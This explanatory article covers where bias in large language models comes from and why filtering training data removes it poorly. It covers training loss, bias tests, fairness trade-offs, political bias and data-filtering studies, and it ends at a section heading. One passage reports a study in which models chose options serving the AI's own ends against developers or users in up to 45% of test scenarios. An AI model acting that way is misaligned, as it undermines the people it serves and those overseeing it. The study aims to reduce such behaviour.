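# Why bias is hard to remove from large language models, and why output guardrails are a fragile remedy

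## What bias in a language model is and how training produces it

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, and so do many programs that summarise documents, screen job applications or moderate online discussions. A model learns patterns from its training text, and some of those patterns are prejudices. Bias here means a systematic difference, not justified by the task, in how a model describes or treats social groups or viewpoints. The survey *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2024) separates representational harm, such as stereotypes and slurs, from allocational harm, where one group ends up with fewer jobs, loans or treatments. As the survey acknowledges, the term "bias" is normative, since somebody has to decide which differences a task justifies.

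### How a model learns

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while people use the model.

Training has two stages, pretraining and post-training. In pretraining, the network processes a corpus, the body of text that the developer has collected, much of it from the web. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the training algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that did come next. The training mixture for Meta's Llama 4 models held more than 30 trillion tokens of text, images and video, according to the company's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025). After pretraining, the network will continue any text in the style of its corpus, whether that text is a recipe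 or a racist rant. Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. Developers give the network sample answers to imitate, have people or other models rate its own answers, and adjust the weights to make answers like those the raters preferred more likely.

Pretraining transfers bias from the corpus to the model through its scoring rule, the cross-entropy loss. At each position, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that actually followed. The penalty is near zero when the model confidently predicts the right token and large when it confidently predicts a wrong one.

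Suppose the corpus contains many comparable sentences about nurses, along the lines of "The nurse checked the chart before ___ went home", and that 80% of them continue with "she" and 20% with "he". Nothing in the sentences tells the two cases apart, so the network has to settle on one probability, q, for "she". Its average penalty is

L(q) = −0.8 ln(q) − 0.2 ln(1 − q)

If the model gives "she" and "he" equal probability, so that q, the probability of "she", is 0.5, the average loss is 0.69. At q = 0.99 the average loss is 0.93, because the loss on sentences with "he" becomes very large. The minimum, 0.50, is at q = 0.8, exactly the share of "she" in the corpus. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) states more generally that minimising cross-entropy amounts to minimising the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the distribution of the data, so the probabilities come to reflect the frequencies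 in the training text.

A model that gave "she" and "he" equal chances after "nurse" would therefore be worse by the only measure that pretraining applies. The formula has no term for the source of the 80%, which could be the workforce, a stereotype, or old hospital novels.

### Why output can be more skewed than the data

The system picks each token using these probabilities, adjusted by a setting called temperature. It raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At T = 1 the probabilities stay at 0.8 for "she" and 0.2 for "he", so the system writes "she" 80% of the time. At T = 0.5 it squares them to get 0.64 and 0.04, which rescale to 0.94 and 0.06. If the system always takes the most likely token, it writes "she" every time, even though a fifth of the nurses in the corpus were men. Developers lower the temperature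 mainly to get more predictable text, but this also increases the skew.

The effect can be much weaker in real models. *Who Gets Unmasked?* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, wrote female protagonists in 78.6% of its stories at temperature 1 and in 81.7% when it always chose the most likely token. In the toy calculation, the share would have jumped to 100%. This is plausibly because the nurse example has a single context, whereas story prompts differ, and each may already strongly favor a woman or a man. Lowering the temperature has little effect on prompts that already strongly favor one gender.

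Other skews are far larger. *SPAGBias* (2026) compared the genders that six models associate with places with figures for the people who live or work there. Men make up about a third of nursing-home residents in the United States, but the models gave them an average probability of 2.2%. Women hold roughly 27–37% of industrial and manufacturing jobs worldwide, but the models placed them in factories and industrial parks with a probability of 4.3%. Because these figures describe the world rather than the training text, some of the exaggeration may come from what people write. Some may also come from the network itself. *LLM Biases* (Han, Hu and Zhang, 2026) shows mathematically that, in recommendation systems built on the same type of network, small differences in frequency can grow into disproportionate differences in exposure.

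A finished model's bias can differ from the patterns in its training data rather than simply exaggerating them. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) compared speech-translation models with their own training data, term by term, and found that none closely followed the gender frequencies there. The models had instead learned a broader masculine tendency. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) had ten models write stories about people in 106 occupations, with 7,950 stories per model. The median share of men across these occupations is 47% in US labour statistics, but it was below 20% in every model's stories. Next-word prediction on web text is unlikely to have produced so many extra women. Post-training is the obvious candidate, though these figures alone cannot prove it. Frequencies in the training data explain a model's initial bias, but anything the developer does afterwards can change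 that bias, sometimes overcorrecting it.

### Harmful outputs and biased patterns

Some bias is visible in a single harmful output, such as a slur or a paragraph claiming that some religion breeds criminals. A reader, or a classifier (a model that assigns texts to categories such as safe or unsafe), can recognise it from the text alone.

The sentence "The nurse said she would be back at six" is fine on its own. A model could write it a thousand times without bias, provided that "he" appeared often enough in its other stories about nurses. If "he" rarely appeared, the stories would be biased as a collection, even though no single story was. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the paper that introduced DeepMind's model Gopher, calls this distributional bias and defines it as bias "not apparent in a single sample" that emerges over many.

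If a model writes "she" for 94% of its nurses and the corpus does so for 80%, telling the two rates apart with any confidence takes several dozen stories. Smaller differences take far more. Ten stories with ten female nurses would prove very little, because a model that matched the corpus would produce the same result about one time in nine.

A language model's bias can be too small to notice in any single answer but measurable across many. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026) reports an audit by Princeton researchers during the 2026 US midterm elections. In it, 160 users asked ChatGPT the same political questions through their own accounts, twice with its memory of earlier conversations switched on and twice with it off. Two other AI models then rated each answer's slant from −3 (Democratic) to +3 (Republican), without knowing which answers had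 drawn on memory. In the preliminary results, memory moved answers towards the user's own party by about a tenth of a standard deviation, or roughly 0.1 points on the scale. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice recommended a candidate outright. A guardrail, a component outside the model that checks its inputs or outputs, usually checks them one at a time, so it could flag those two answers but would miss the overall tilt.

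A simple comparison can reveal some patterns of bias without a large sample. If a model recommends Jamal for the post room and Greg for management, neither recommendation is offensive by itself, but swapping the names on the two CVs and asking again would help show whether the names affected the recommendations.

### Explicit and implicit bias, and how to test for them

A language model's bias is explicit when it appears in answers to direct questions about a group, and implicit when it appears in associations or decisions prompted by questions that don't look like tests of prejudice. The terms come from psychology, but when applied to a model they describe the kind of question that reveals the bias, not an inner life.

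Question benchmarks test for explicit bias. BBQ, a widely used one, includes items that describe people from different groups and pose an unflattering question about one of them without giving the facts needed to answer it. The right answer is that there is not enough information. In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4, then among the best models, was close to unbiased by this test, giving the right answer on 98% of such items.

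They then gave eight models a different task. Each prompt contained two labels, such as "girl" and "boy", and a shuffled list of words, and told the model to write one label after each word. The score adds the share of girl-labelled words that fit the stereotype of girls to the share of boy-labelled words that fit the stereotype of boys, then subtracts 1. An even mixture scores 0 and a perfect match with the stereotype scores 1. In a typical answer, GPT-4 labelled seven school subjects "girl", five of them humanities, and seven "boy", five of them sciences, for a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. When the labels were "black" and "white", GPT-4 put all eight unpleasant words with "black" and all eight pleasant ones with "white", for a score of 1. Across the eight models, the bias was statistically significant for 19 of the 21 stereotypes they tested.

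Bai and colleagues also tested whether the models' word associations carried over into decisions. They had GPT-4 write short profiles of a Black and a white job candidate, then recommend one for a secretarial post and the other for an executive post. It tended to recommend the Black candidate for the secretarial post. The models refused only about 20% of such decision tasks, which suggests that post-training had not taught them to treat these questions as sensitive.

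The word test can make a bias look larger than it is because it forces a choice. The same arithmetic that turns 80% into 100% can turn a mild lean into a unanimous result, and after the first few pairs a model also tends to continue the pattern. A score of eight out of eight therefore measures how consistent an association is more than how strong it is. The decision biases in the same experiments were weaker. Researchers have also long argued about what the human version, the Implicit Association Test, measures when it times how fast people pair words. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one interpretation, that the test picks up statistical regularities in a person's surroundings rather than deep-seated prejudice. Whether or not that is true of people, it fits language models very well, since simple programs that represent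 words only by which other words appear near them in ordinary text show associations much like those in the human data.

Another method is sentence completion, in which the tester supplies an opening and looks at what the model adds. In *Guilt by Association*, Chen, West and Gonen (2026) used it along with direct questions to see how little it takes to trigger a stereotype. They told nine models that someone "walked past" a place such as a flower shop or a cosmetics store, and asked for the person's likely gender. In a control prompt, the person walked down the street. Concepts with a feminine stereotype raised the share of "female" answers from 14.2% to 34.8%. Averaged over all concepts, including masculine ones, a concept's mere presence in the scene produced 73% of the shift that appeared when the person shopped there or otherwise took part. Most gender tests would miss this effect because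 they attach the stereotype to the person in question.

A control prompt makes it possible to interpret the result of a bias test, and paired prompts are the strictest form of control. The tester writes two prompts that are identical except for one detail, such as the name on a CV or the dialect of a request, and compares the answers over many pairs. Any systematic difference between the answers must come from that detail. This is the most direct way to detect bias in a model's decisions, and it doesn't require access to the weights.

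### What would an unbiased model do?

Each of these tests needs a baseline, and the nurse pronoun doesn't have an obvious one. In a country where nine in ten nurses are women, a model that writes "she" nine times in ten describes the workforce accurately, but it also repeats today's division of labour in every story and schoolbook exercise it writes. An even split avoids that but misrepresents who works as a nurse. A developer who chooses workforce figures still has to decide which country and year to use. The models in *More Women, Same Stereotypes* produced a larger share of female characters than either the labour figures or an even split would give, and a reader who wants fiction to make up for generations of male heroes might still call that progress.

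When a model sorts people instead of describing them, part of the disagreement about bias is mathematical. For example, a model might assess two groups of 100 loan applicants and flag those likely to default, where more people in group A will actually default than in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will default | 50 | 20 |
| Will repay | 50 | 80 |
| Defaulters the model flags | 40 | 16 |
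| Repayers the model flags | 10 | 4 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 80% | 80% |
| Share of defaulters caught | 80% | 80% |
| Share of repayers wrongly flagged | 20% | 5% |

A flag means the same thing in both groups, and the model catches defaulters equally well in both. Yet a reliable borrower in group A is four times as likely to lose the loan. Raising the wrongful flags in group B to 20% would equalise that rate, but then 16 of the 32 flags there would be wrong, and a flag would mean 50% in one group and 80% in the other. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived the equation behind this:

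FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of the group that has the property; FPR is the share of people without the property whom the model flags; PPV is the share of flags that are correct; and FNR is the share of people with the property whom the model misses. If two groups have different base rates but the same PPV, they cannot have both the same FPR and the same FNR.

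A dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants in the United States for their risk of reoffending, prompted this work. Journalists at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. The tool's maker answered, also correctly, that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. In the data that Chouldechova analysed, 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With those rates, even if the ratings are equally reliable for both groups and miss the same share of reoffenders in each, the equation implies that Black defendants who do not reoffend will be about 1.6 times as likely as white ones to be rated high-risk.

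*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a broader version for scores that are probabilities. It considers three conditions: in each group, 30% of the people with a score of 30% have the property, and likewise for other scores; people who have the property get the same average score in every group; and people who do not have it also get the same average score across groups. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates, and they can hold approximately only if one of those is approximately true. The theorem does not determine which condition to give up. It also takes the base rates as given, but in the COMPAS debate "reoffending" meant a new arrest, which depends on the police as well as the defendant. The UK government's *LLM Bias* guidance concludes that an organisation should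 record which trade-off it accepted, why, and who approved it.

### The dispute over political bias

People disagree even about which way models lean politically. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it said that all leading models "historically have leaned left" on debated topics, attributed this to the training data available on the internet, and said it would remove the bias. Meta reported that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2% of questions on such topics, down from 7% for Llama 3.3, and gave answers with a strong political lean half as often as Llama 3.3 and about as often as Elon Musk's Grok.

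A Stanford study described by Harrison (2025) supported the premise, finding that Republicans and Democrats alike perceived a left-leaning slant in popular models. But Axios' *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (2025) cited university research from 2023 in which Llama, Meta's own model, gave the most right-wing authoritarian answers. Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute called Meta's move an overture to the Trump administration. The LGBTQ+ organisation GLAAD complained that Llama 4 was already bringing up discredited conversion therapies in the name of presenting both sides. Much of the dispute is over whether a neutral answer gives each camp equal room or follows the evidence when it favours one side, so people who disagree about this will see the same adjustment as either a correction or a new bias.

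How bias is measured matters just as much. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) scored answers to about 500 questions for faults such as one-sided coverage, opinions presented as the model's own, and refusals without good reason. It estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real responses show any sign of political bias. That figure counts individual responses, whereas the tilt that the Princeton researchers later measured is an average over many responses and could exist even if every one of them passed. Definitions also differ on refusals. OpenAI counts an unjustified refusal as bias and Meta advertises a falling refusal rate, while Jesse Dodge of the Allen Institute for AI told Axios that refusals are an important part of a usable model.

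Results also vary by country. Before Sweden's 2026 election, researchers had six models write about 148,000 texts on 107 political issues and compared them with the positions of the Swedish parties. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports that only Grok stood out, on migration, crime and gender. This does not contradict the Stanford finding, because the political middle in Sweden differs from that in the United States. A left-right scale can also miss a bias entirely. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* found that major models are significantly less likely to criticise governments that restrict free expression.

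### Where a developer can intervene

Once a developer has picked a target, there are several places to push a model towards it. Gallegos and colleagues sort the methods by stage, from the data to the finished output, and the UK government guidance recommends starting with the cheap ones, such as instructions in the prompt, and keeping changes to the model itself for high-stakes uses. The main points of intervention are:

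- the training text, where a developer can remove, add or reweight documents before pretraining;
- the weights, where model editing changes selected numbers without retraining the whole network;
- the activations, the temporary numbers that the network computes while it processes a particular text;
- post-training, where examples and ratings steer the model towards some answers and away from others;
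- the surroundings of the finished model, where a developer can add standing instructions to every request and put guardrails around what goes in and what comes out.

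## Why the training text cannot simply be cleaned

A language model learns its first prejudices from text, but filtering that text before training is a rather poor way to prevent bias. Developers already discard most of the web text they collect, and they could try to discard the racist and sexist parts too. Filtering does work well against some kinds of text, and the size of the corpus is only a small part of the reason it works badly against bias.

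### How much text there is, and who can see it

Many corpora start from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of web pages. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) studies a public pool of the archive's text up to the end of 2022, which holds 240 trillion tokens, or about 180 trillion words. At 250 words a minute, six million people working ordinary office hours would need about a year to read it, and they would judge some of it differently.

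Outsiders can inspect this pool because its makers published it, but the corpora behind commercial models are mostly closed. Since 1 January 2026, a California law, AB 2013, has required developers to post a summary of their training data. Jones Day's *California Bill Will Require Disclosures About Data Used in Training AI Models* (2025) explains that the summary must state, among other things, whether the data include personal information and when the developer collected them. Mondaq's *California's AI Training Data Transparency Law Takes Effect* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google posted their summaries on time, that xAI challenged the law in court, and that the law sets no specific penalty. According to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026), the first summaries from OpenAI and Anthropic described the data broadly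 and gave no detail about particular datasets.

The European Union requires a summary of training data that follows an official template, but Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* found none from OpenAI, Google or xAI. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, companies' average transparency score fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 in a year, and training data was among the subjects on which they disclosed least. Meta, for example, published no technical report on Llama 4, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*.

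Several developers say they filter harmful text out of their corpora. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that none of these statements gave precise details of what the developer had removed, how much, by what method, or how it had checked the result. Most public knowledge of filtering therefore comes from open corpora and from models far smaller than the ones people use.

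### How a filtering pipeline works

A filtering pipeline runs each document through a series of tests, usually starting with those that need the least compute. Mohri and colleagues ran several standard filters over a random sample of about 670 million tokens from their pool and measured how much text survived.

| Filter | What it keeps | Share of tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| English | Documents that a small classifier scores as English | 28.2% |
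| Repetition | Documents without too many duplicate lines, paragraphs or phrases | 45.3% |
| Stop words | Documents with at least two occurrences of very common English words, such as "the" or "of" | 50.4% |
| RefinedWeb | Documents that pass all of the above and other similar rules | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb documents that also survive deduplication and a quality classifier | 2.1% |

The figures for English, repetition and stop words are each for one filter applied alone to the raw pool, while those for RefinedWeb and DCLM-Baseline are for whole pipelines. If the three single filters removed pages independently of one another, together they would leave about 6% of the text. RefinedWeb leaves 13% even though it adds further rules, so the filters must remove many of the same pages, such as a page of Turkish product codes, which fails all three.

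None of these filters is designed to detect prejudice, but some affect it anyway. An article that a hundred websites have copied counts a hundred times until deduplication removes the copies. A quality classifier learns from examples of text that its makers consider good. If they choose encyclopedia articles, it will favour the subjects and people that encyclopedias cover.

Developers usually filter out hateful or obscene text with a blocklist or a classifier. A blocklist removes any document that contains a listed word, and checking for those words takes very little computation. A classifier takes more because a neural network has to process the text, but it can use context to tell a racist post from a history of racism, at least sometimes.

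### What a small error rate does to a large corpus

Even a good classifier's small error rate affects a great many documents in a corpus of billions. *TBDFiltering* (Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues, 2026) counted 5.85 billion documents in FineWeb, a public web corpus. Suppose a somewhat smaller corpus has 3.8 billion documents, and 1% of them contain text the developer wants to remove. Suppose also that the classifier catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

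| | Harmful documents | Harmless documents |
|---|---|---|
| In the corpus | 38.0 million | 3,762 million |
| Removed | 34.2 million | 37.6 million |
| Left in | 3.8 million | 3,724.4 million |

The classifier removes about as many harmless documents as there were harmful ones in the original text, and more than half of what it removes is harmless. It also misses 3.8 million harmful documents. A stricter setting would catch some of those but would also remove more harmless documents.

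False positives tend to concentrate in particular kinds of text. Losing 1% of the harmless text would hardly matter if the losses were random, because a model can learn English well from the other 99%. The best evidence that the losses are concentrated comes from a corpus that many early language models learned from.

### What the C4 blocklist removed

The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4) comes from a single Common Crawl snapshot from April 2019. Its makers removed every document containing any word on the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", which was originally compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting rude phrases. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the corpus with and without this filter and compared the two versions.

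The blocklist cut the corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million, a loss of 8%, and from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion, a loss of 21%. The removed documents were therefore more than three times as long on average as those that stayed, roughly 1,400 tokens against 430. This is to be expected from a rule that removes a whole document for one word, because a long court judgment or medical text has many more chances to contain "sex" than a short product page.

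Dodge and colleagues sorted a random 100,000 of the removed documents into 50 clusters by topic. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine, law and politics. The blocklist was more likely to remove documents containing words for sexual orientations, such as "lesbian", "gay" and "bisexual", than documents containing words for racial or ethnic groups. In a hand-checked sample of 50 removed documents, most were the sexual or offensive text the blocklist was meant to remove, but 22% of those that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" were neither sexual nor offensive. Several of these harmless documents discussed same-sex marriage or dating, and would have shown a model gay people leading ordinary lives.

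The blocklist also affected dialects unequally, removing 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. Part of the reason is that the same word can be a slur from one speaker and a greeting from another, and the list includes one of the best-known examples. Dodge and colleagues assigned the dialects with a statistical model built from tweets and US census data, which is a crude method for long web pages, but a nearly sevenfold difference is hard to attribute to measurement error alone.

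The blocklist explains only part of the shortage. In the finished corpus, only 0.07% of documents were in African American English. The removal rates imply that the share was about 0.11% before the blocklist was applied, so most of the shortage already existed. The crawled pages may contain little of the dialect, earlier filters may have removed it, or the dialect model may have failed to recognise it. One earlier step in C4 kept only pages that a language detector scored as English with at least 99% confidence, and such a detector may well give lower scores to a dialect than to newspaper text.

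Blocklists miss text that insults a group in polite words. Dodge and colleagues recommended against using them on web corpora. Few developers followed this advice completely, and for some purposes those who didn't may have been right.

### Bias is a matter of frequencies and gaps

A better classifier would make fewer of these mistakes, but it would still judge one document at a time, which is a deeper problem.

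In the earlier example, 80% of the nurses in the corpus are "she". To reach an even split by deletion, a developer would have to remove three of every four "she" sentences. Each is unobjectionable, and the text gives a classifier no basis for choosing which to keep. The sentences also contain information about age, pay, nationality and hospital routine, so deleting them would unintentionally shift other ratios.

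Dodge and colleagues found a similar pattern in C4 itself. They put 294,000 questions to UnifiedQA, a question-answering model whose pretraining included C4. Each question described people from two ethnic groups and asked something the description could not settle, such as which of them was a bad driver. Of the 15 ethnicities tested, the model treated "Jewish" among the most favourably and "Arab" among the least. They then counted the positive and negative words in C4 paragraphs that mentioned either group. The proportion that were positive was 73.2% for "Jewish" and 65.7% for "Arab".

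A reader cannot see a gap of 7.5 percentage points in any single paragraph. To close it by deletion, a developer would have to remove about 30% of the negative words that appear near "Arab", and many of those presumably come from accurate reports about wars. The gap was 4.5 points in New York Times articles and absent from Al Jazeera articles, so the choice of newspapers alters the bias even if no article is prejudiced. Dodge and colleagues noted that they had shown only a correlation between the corpus and the model's answers, but the way the training loss works makes a causal link likely.

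Some of the bias comes from missing text, which either nobody wrote or the crawl never collected. Just over half of the pages in C4 came from servers in the United States. For every 10,000 of those American pages, there were about 340 from India and 3 from Nigeria, although both countries have many millions of English speakers. Many websites use servers abroad, so the real gaps are probably smaller. Filtering can't fill these gaps because it only removes text. If a corpus contains little about Lagos beyond fraud and traffic, deleting the pages about fraud adds nothing about the rest of life in the city.

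### Where filtering does work

Filtering has worked much better against specialist knowledge. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to train models with knowledge of biology but not medicine. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous subjects such as bioweapons, because the models in the experiment were too small to show dangerous abilities even without filtering.

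The researchers filtered single tokens instead of whole documents, since a page about farming may contain one sentence about vaccines. To get labelled examples, they applied a sparse autoencoder to an existing model, Gemma 2. This tool breaks a network's activations down into features that people can often interpret. They labelled a token "medical" if it strongly activated at least two features that responded to medical text, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one. They trained a much smaller classifier, with 224 million weights, to reproduce those labels and used it to screen the corpus. During pretraining, they either gave the network no training signal from the medical tokens or replaced those tokens with a blank marker.

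With the blank markers, the largest model, which had 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When whole documents were removed instead, the fraction was about one thirtieth. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. They did slightly worse in biology and not noticeably worse in other subjects. Filtering had a stronger effect on larger models.

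When Rathi and Radford flipped some of the labels at random, even a small rise in the error rate made the filter much less effective. They could compensate for a poor classifier by setting it to remove anything remotely suspicious, but this also removed more harmless text, and making up for that loss took larger models.

O'Brien and colleagues designed a two-stage filter to remove knowledge related to biological weapons from training text. The first stage checked each document against a blocklist of technical terms and cleared more than 91% of them. A classifier then checked the rest. They estimated that filtering used 0.83% as much computing power as training the model. For the main pretraining text, they applied a stricter rule and removed every document the blocklist caught, 8.4% of the total. The resulting models, with 6.9 billion weights, did no better than chance on the harder form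 of the test of this knowledge, and about as well as before on general knowledge. They still lacked this knowledge after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the relevant biology, more than ten times what other safeguards had withstood. However, they could use the information if someone pasted it into the prompt.

A blocklist worked well here, although blocklist filtering did a lot of damage in C4. A rule that also removes harmless virology papers is tolerable when the developer doesn't want the model to know virology. The vocabulary also helps, because few people write about viral genetics without using technical terms.

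O'Brien and colleagues doubted that their success would carry over to other behaviour. They pointed to two groups that had filtered toxic text out of pretraining. The resulting models were sometimes easier to prompt into harmful answers, even after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues speculated that filtering works on precise knowledge that comes from a small number of documents, but fails on general tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can display without any specific knowledge. Rathi and Radford suggest a mechanism consistent with this explanation, in which a model without medical training can recognise a medical question by its unfamiliar words, but the words in a toxic sentence also occur in harmless sentences throughout the corpus.

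Bias looks much more like toxicity than virology in this respect. "Nurse", "she" and "Arab" are ordinary words, and no developer would want a model that had never seen them.

### Rewriting, balancing and adding text

Toxic text may nonetheless be a source of bias. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) tested this directly in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, using very small models that learn from about 100 million words, roughly as many as a child has encountered by age 13. They first checked that these models responded to older debiasing methods in much the same way as BERT, a widely used language model from 2018. Then they changed the corpus, trained a new model each time, and measured how often it preferred a stereotyped sentence to an unstereotyped one.

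About 3.4% of the sentences in the corpus used by Trhlik and colleagues were toxic or hateful, even though it was assembled with children in mind. Removing those sentences reduced the measured bias significantly and made the model slightly worse at language. Bias and ability rise together in such models, so anything that damages a model can make it look fairer. To control for this, the researchers removed the same number of harmless sentences instead. Ability fell by the same amount but bias fell much less, which indicates that the toxic sentences themselves had been contributing to the bias.

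Trhlik and colleagues also had a large language model, Llama 3.3, rewrite the toxic sentences politely while keeping their meaning. Bias barely changed. They suspect that the rewriting model introduced its own biases into the corpus. The bias may also have been in the meaning of the original sentences, since a polite sentence can still link a group with crime.

Balancing worked better than polite rewriting. For every sentence with a gendered term, balancing added a copy with the gender reversed, which made the corpus 59% larger. These copies clearly kept bias down, while a control that duplicated randomly chosen sentences to the same extent did little. Having a language model randomly swap references to gender and race throughout the corpus reduced bias further and slightly improved the trained model's language.

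These results are encouraging, but the setting is modest. The models fill in blanks in short English sentences and are too weak to be tested on hiring decisions or long answers. Trhlik and colleagues recommend such models for exploration only. Swapping also requires pairs of words. "He" and "she" form a pair, but there is no obvious partner for a nationality that the corpus hardly mentions, or for a slant in political coverage. Swapping can even make a true sentence false. If "Women won the vote in 1920" becomes "Men won the vote in 1920", the corpus contains a false statement about American men.

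A developer can also add new text instead of removing existing text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this on a different problem, the tendency of models to behave like the rogue machines in the stories and articles they were trained on. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights and gave them scenarios with two options, one of which was misaligned, meaning that it served the AI's own ends against the wishes of its developers or users. A model trained on an ordinary corpus chose the misaligned option 45% of the time. Filtering out most discussion of AI, which meant replacing 9.3% of the pretraining documents, reduced this to 31%. Adding artificial documents about well-behaved AI systems to the unfiltered corpus, amounting to about 1% of the tokens, reduced it to 9%.

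The added documents described situations like those in the test, which made the result look better than it otherwise would have. But on a separate set of questions, for which Tice and colleagues had written no documents, the added documents still lowered the rate from 40% to 6%, while filtering lowered it to 22%. Much of the difference remained after post-training. Average scores on standard tests of ability dropped by at most four percentage points.

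Nobody has shown that the same recipe works as well on social bias. How an AI system should behave is one topic, and a model has a fairly clear cue when a question concerns it. Stereotypes about nurses, Nigerians and the elderly appear in every kind of text, and each would need its own documents. Still, adding text suits biases that come from how often words appear together. In the C4 example, a developer could close the gap by adding enough text to raise the number of positive words near "Arab" by about 43%, without deleting any accurate news reports. Adding text is also the only one of these methods that can supply material the training text lacks. But if a language model writes the new documents, they may carry its biases, as the rewritten sentences perhaps did.

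### The case for no filter at all

Deleting text may also make a model less capable. Mohri and colleagues asked which version of their web sample would produce the best model with unlimited computing power. They trained models of different sizes for different lengths of time, on the unfiltered sample and on five filtered versions, and measured how well each model predicted text it had not seen. Small models did better when trained on filtered text, but models with about 330 million weights or more did best when trained on the unfiltered sample, given enough passes through the data.

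They then made the corpus worse on purpose. Adding strings of random letters did almost no lasting harm to the larger models. Adding documents with their words in scrambled order helped one of these models, even when there were twice as many scrambled documents as real ones. A scrambled sentence about the capital of France still puts "France" near "Paris", and a large network seems able to learn from such associations and still write ordinary prose.

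Mohri and colleagues estimate that using the full pool without any filter would start to work better than filtering it at around 10^30 arithmetic operations. That is about two thousand times more than the largest training runs, which they put at around 5 × 10^26. They extrapolated this estimate from samples of at most 10 billion tokens. Until training runs reach that scale, filters for quality remain worthwhile.

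The more important limitation is that they did not measure bias. They mainly measured prediction loss, along with performance on some standard tests of knowledge and common sense. A lower loss on web text means that a model more closely matches the frequencies there, including stereotyped ones. The finding that training worked best without a filter therefore doesn't show that the unfiltered model was fairer, and it may even have been less fair.

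Mohri and colleagues expect irrelevant text to have little effect on large models, but they make an exception for text that gives the wrong answer in a familiar context, such as many sentences stating that the capital of France is Copenhagen. They found little of this in a brief check of subjects like astronomy and world religions, where documents that supported the right answer far outnumbered those that contradicted it. A stereotype is rather like the Copenhagen sentences because it concerns what follows a given word in a given context, so there is no reason to expect a bigger network to treat it as noise.

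### What is still impractical

Classifiers can now process an entire training corpus, so the old objection that cleaning one is impractical because nobody could read it largely no longer holds. Running text through a network takes about two arithmetic operations per weight per token. A classifier the size of Rathi and Radford's could process all 240 trillion tokens with about 0.02% of the computing power of a training run of 5 × 10^26 operations. A far more capable model with 8 billion weights could do it with less than 1%.

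Having one of the best models grade every document is still expensive, and Busa-Fekete and colleagues, most of them at Google, say this doesn't scale to billions of documents. Their method groups similar documents into a tree of clusters and has a language model grade up to 100 samples from a cluster. It keeps the whole cluster if nearly all the samples are good, discards it if nearly all are bad, and otherwise splits it and samples again. Fewer than 10% of the pieces of text needed a grade, and models trained on the selected text did 1–5% better on average than models trained on a random selection.

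The method depends on good and bad documents ending up in different clusters. Spam and recipes do, but sentences about female nurses and sentences about male nurses will mostly end up in the same cluster, correctly, because they are about the same thing. Cheap labels help a developer find text that is bad in itself. They can also help with counting, which is probably their best use against bias. A model could record who appears as a nurse, a criminal or an engineer across a whole corpus. However much computing power is available, somebody still has to decide what the counts should be for thousands of combinations of groups and roles.

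Checking whether a change to the corpus worked also still takes a lot of computing, because the only sure way is to train a model on the new corpus and test it. Each run by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 hours on an Nvidia H100, a chip for training AI, even though the models were small and their training was short. Scaled up in proportion to a run of 5 × 10^26 operations, the same experiment would take over 400 million hours. A developer could perhaps do that once per model, but not for every idea about how to balance the text about nurses. Developers can try ideas first on small models like those of Trhlik and colleagues, which take about 30 hours of computing each, but a large model may respond differently.

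Tice and colleagues found that, for the problem they studied, most of the benefit remained when they added the chosen documents only in the last tenth of the training before post-training. A developer could therefore start from a nearly finished model and try several versions without training each one from scratch. Even this requires access to the weights and a lot of hardware. A company that discovers a bias in a model already in use will want a much smaller repair, and the smallest would be to find the weights responsible and change only those.

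## Why a model has no stored belief that can be looked up and corrected

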